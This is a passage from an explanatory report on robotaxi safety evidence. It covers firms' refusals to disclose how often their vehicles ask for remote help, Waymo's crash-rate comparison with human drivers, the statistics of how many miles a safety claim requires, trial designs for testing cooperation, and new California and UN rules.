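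Five of the companies gave reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request help. Interiano wrote that the frequency of Aurora's requests varies and that details of its remote operations are commercially sensitive. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies don't measure it in a standard way. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Waymo wrote that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how its software performs, partly because most requests resolve themselves, and that publishing it would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. Motional and Zoox gave neither a figure nor a reason.

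May Mobility has the best argument, which is that companies' rates would not be comparable if one counted every automatic question and another counted only those that an agent answers. A common definition would solve that problem. Waymo is right that a request rate means little by itself, as the invented example shows, but that is a reason to publish it alongside figures for wrong answers and unsafe acts. If companies fear competitors, that is a reason to give the figures to a regulator in confidence. Waymo objected partly because a letter to a senator offered no legal protection.

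### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

There is much more information about crashes. Waymo regularly updates a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
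|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the first figure would make it look twice as dangerous as it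 is.

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, an adjustment that favours Waymo. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The other two rows have no such correction.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, judging from the percentages, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance in the long run could plausibly have three by chance, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

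Waymo produced this comparison itself, so it needs careful checking. But the company has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, the crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive ones. It includes old cars too, but their age seems to explain little of the difference. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which was still under peer review, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

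The comparison has bigger gaps when used to judge cooperation. It includes a crash only if the Waymo car hits something or something hits it. It therefore leaves out a delayed ambulance, an illegal pass of a school bus, the closed freeway lanes, and a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else.

Waymo's advantage over the benchmark is smallest in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 with injuries, compared with 169 for the benchmark, a reduction of 48%. The reduction at intersections was 96%. A car that stops unexpectedly to wait for help risks a front-to-rear crash, but Waymo does not report how many of the 88 involved a waiting car.

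The results reflect the combined effect of the software, the remote staff and the limits on where the cars drive. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the 82% reduction whether remote agents prevented hundreds of crashes, prevented none or caused a few.

### How many miles a claim requires

Suppose an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, and each event is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

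e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

To show that an event happens less than once every 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive 30 million miles without one. In February 2026, Waymo said its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so this would take it about seven and a half weeks.

| Events during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 in 10 million | Time at 4 million miles a week |
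|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 | 47 million | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 63 million | 16 weeks |

Even a good fleet would often need to drive more than the minimum distance. If its true rate were one event every 20 million miles, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of driving 30 million miles without an event.

Deaths are rarer still. Waymo cites about 40,000 road deaths and 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year in the United States, or one death every 80 million miles. Showing that a fleet is no worse than that would take 240 million miles without a death, which Waymo would need 60 weeks to drive at its February mileage. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

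The software also changes while the fleet accumulates miles. If a company replaced its software every six weeks, a fleet driving four million miles a week would cover only 24 million miles with each version and never reach 30 million. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, which gives a reliable average but can hide a bad update. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 12 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would have about 16 injury crashes instead of eight, but the overall reduction would only fall from 82.1% to 81.3%. Waymo could probably detect the problem by examining that version separately. It could not detect a doubling of serious-injury crashes this way, because at the current rate the fleet has only about one every 90 million miles.

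The 3/n rule also assumes that future miles resemble past ones. Waymo's five areas get little snow, so 271 million miles there are weak evidence about driving in a Michigan winter. A blackout also violates the assumption that events are independent, because it can cause hundreds of them in one evening.

### Testing cooperation by itself

To measure what cooperation contributes, researchers need to compare two systems that differ only in whether they cooperate. Few trials so far have done this. TransAID's motorway trial compared a real road with an emulator, and CoDriving differed from the system it was compared with in more than its use of messages.

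The cleanest method is to run the same simulated scenes twice, once with messages and once without, keeping the traffic and every random choice the same. Suppose a car crashes in 100 of 10,000 scenes without messages and in 70 with them. The messages may have prevented 30 crashes and caused none, or prevented 60 and caused 30. Comparing the two runs of each scene shows which happened, and engineers can then examine each crash that occurred only with messages.

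Adding remote assistance to the test gives four versions of every scene: no help, messages only, remote assistance only, and both. The separate versions matter because the two kinds of help can overlap. If a roadside unit sends cars a message that a lane is clear, they may not need to ask a remote agent about it, and the agent's contribution will look smaller. The simulated agents should take as long and be wrong as often as real ones, or the results will overstate how much they help.

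On real roads, a company could switch on a cooperation feature in a few districts each month, in random order, and compare those districts with the ones still waiting. Since all the districts go through the same seasons and holidays, the comparison largely removes their effects. Choosing whole districts works better than choosing individual cars, because a car that exchanges messages affects the cars behind it. The rest of the software would have to stay the same throughout the trial.

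A staged trial would still struggle to measure injuries. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

If messages cut Waymo's injury-crash rate by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.536 per million miles, a trial would need about 527 million miles in each group to detect the reduction. At four million miles a week across both groups, that would take five years. If cars made 50 long stops per million miles (an invented figure), a trial could detect a one-fifth reduction in those stops with 7 million miles in each group, which would take less than a month. Differences between districts would lengthen both trials.

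Road trials are better suited to measuring frequent events, such as stops and hard braking, and simulations to measuring rare crashes. The company must also check for unsafe acts, because a car might make fewer stops only because it is less cautious.

Engineers should also test what happens when help is deliberately removed. On a test track, they can cut the radio link when a car is halfway across the centre line, or drop 10%, 50% and then all of its messages. They can test staffing by simulating the fleet's busiest hour with half the agents missing. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will take robotaxis out of service, add staff or move work to another centre if necessary. A simulation like this would show whether Zoox acts before cars start blocking junctions.

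Agents' accuracy is easier to measure. A company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' ordinary work when no real car is waiting. If the agents answer all of 300 such questions correctly, their error rate on such scenes is probably below 3/300, or 1%. The scenes should include difficult cases, such as a school bus whose stop arms are partly hidden, and the agents should not be able to tell which questions are tests.

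Waymo may already have useful evidence, because most of its cars' questions are resolved before an agent replies. The company could compare each late answer with what the car did. These are probably the easier questions, though, so close agreement on them would be weak evidence about the rest.

### What regulators now require

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must:

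- respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an electronic order from local officials
- complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy cars commercially (500,000 each for heavy vehicles)
- report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with collisions and mileage
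- meet standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff

Police can now send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. When public safety requires it, the department can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. The 30-second limit covers only how quickly a company answers. The two-minute limit covers only how quickly it sends an instruction to its cars, which a stuck car may be unable to obey. Regulators would need to record when the road was clear.

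Meeting the mileage requirement proves little about injuries, because an average human driver would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash at Waymo's benchmark rate. Test miles are more useful for finding faults. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Applicants with Level 4 or 5 vehicles must also report their mileage, collisions, braking events and immobilisations. That list does not include how often cars asked for help or received a wrong answer, but the department could ask for both because it may request further information.

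International rules for fully autonomous vehicles are not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, whereas UN Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping with a driver ready to take over. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

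Manufacturers would then need a safety case and a safety management system, a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the rules call for credible testing, including simulations and track tests, and for monitoring once vehicles are on the road. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation warns against treating the rules as "the definitive validation" of the technology. Monitoring will be especially important for cooperation, because a car's safety may depend on how many agents are on duty and how many nearby vehicles have radios, and both can change after the car is approved.
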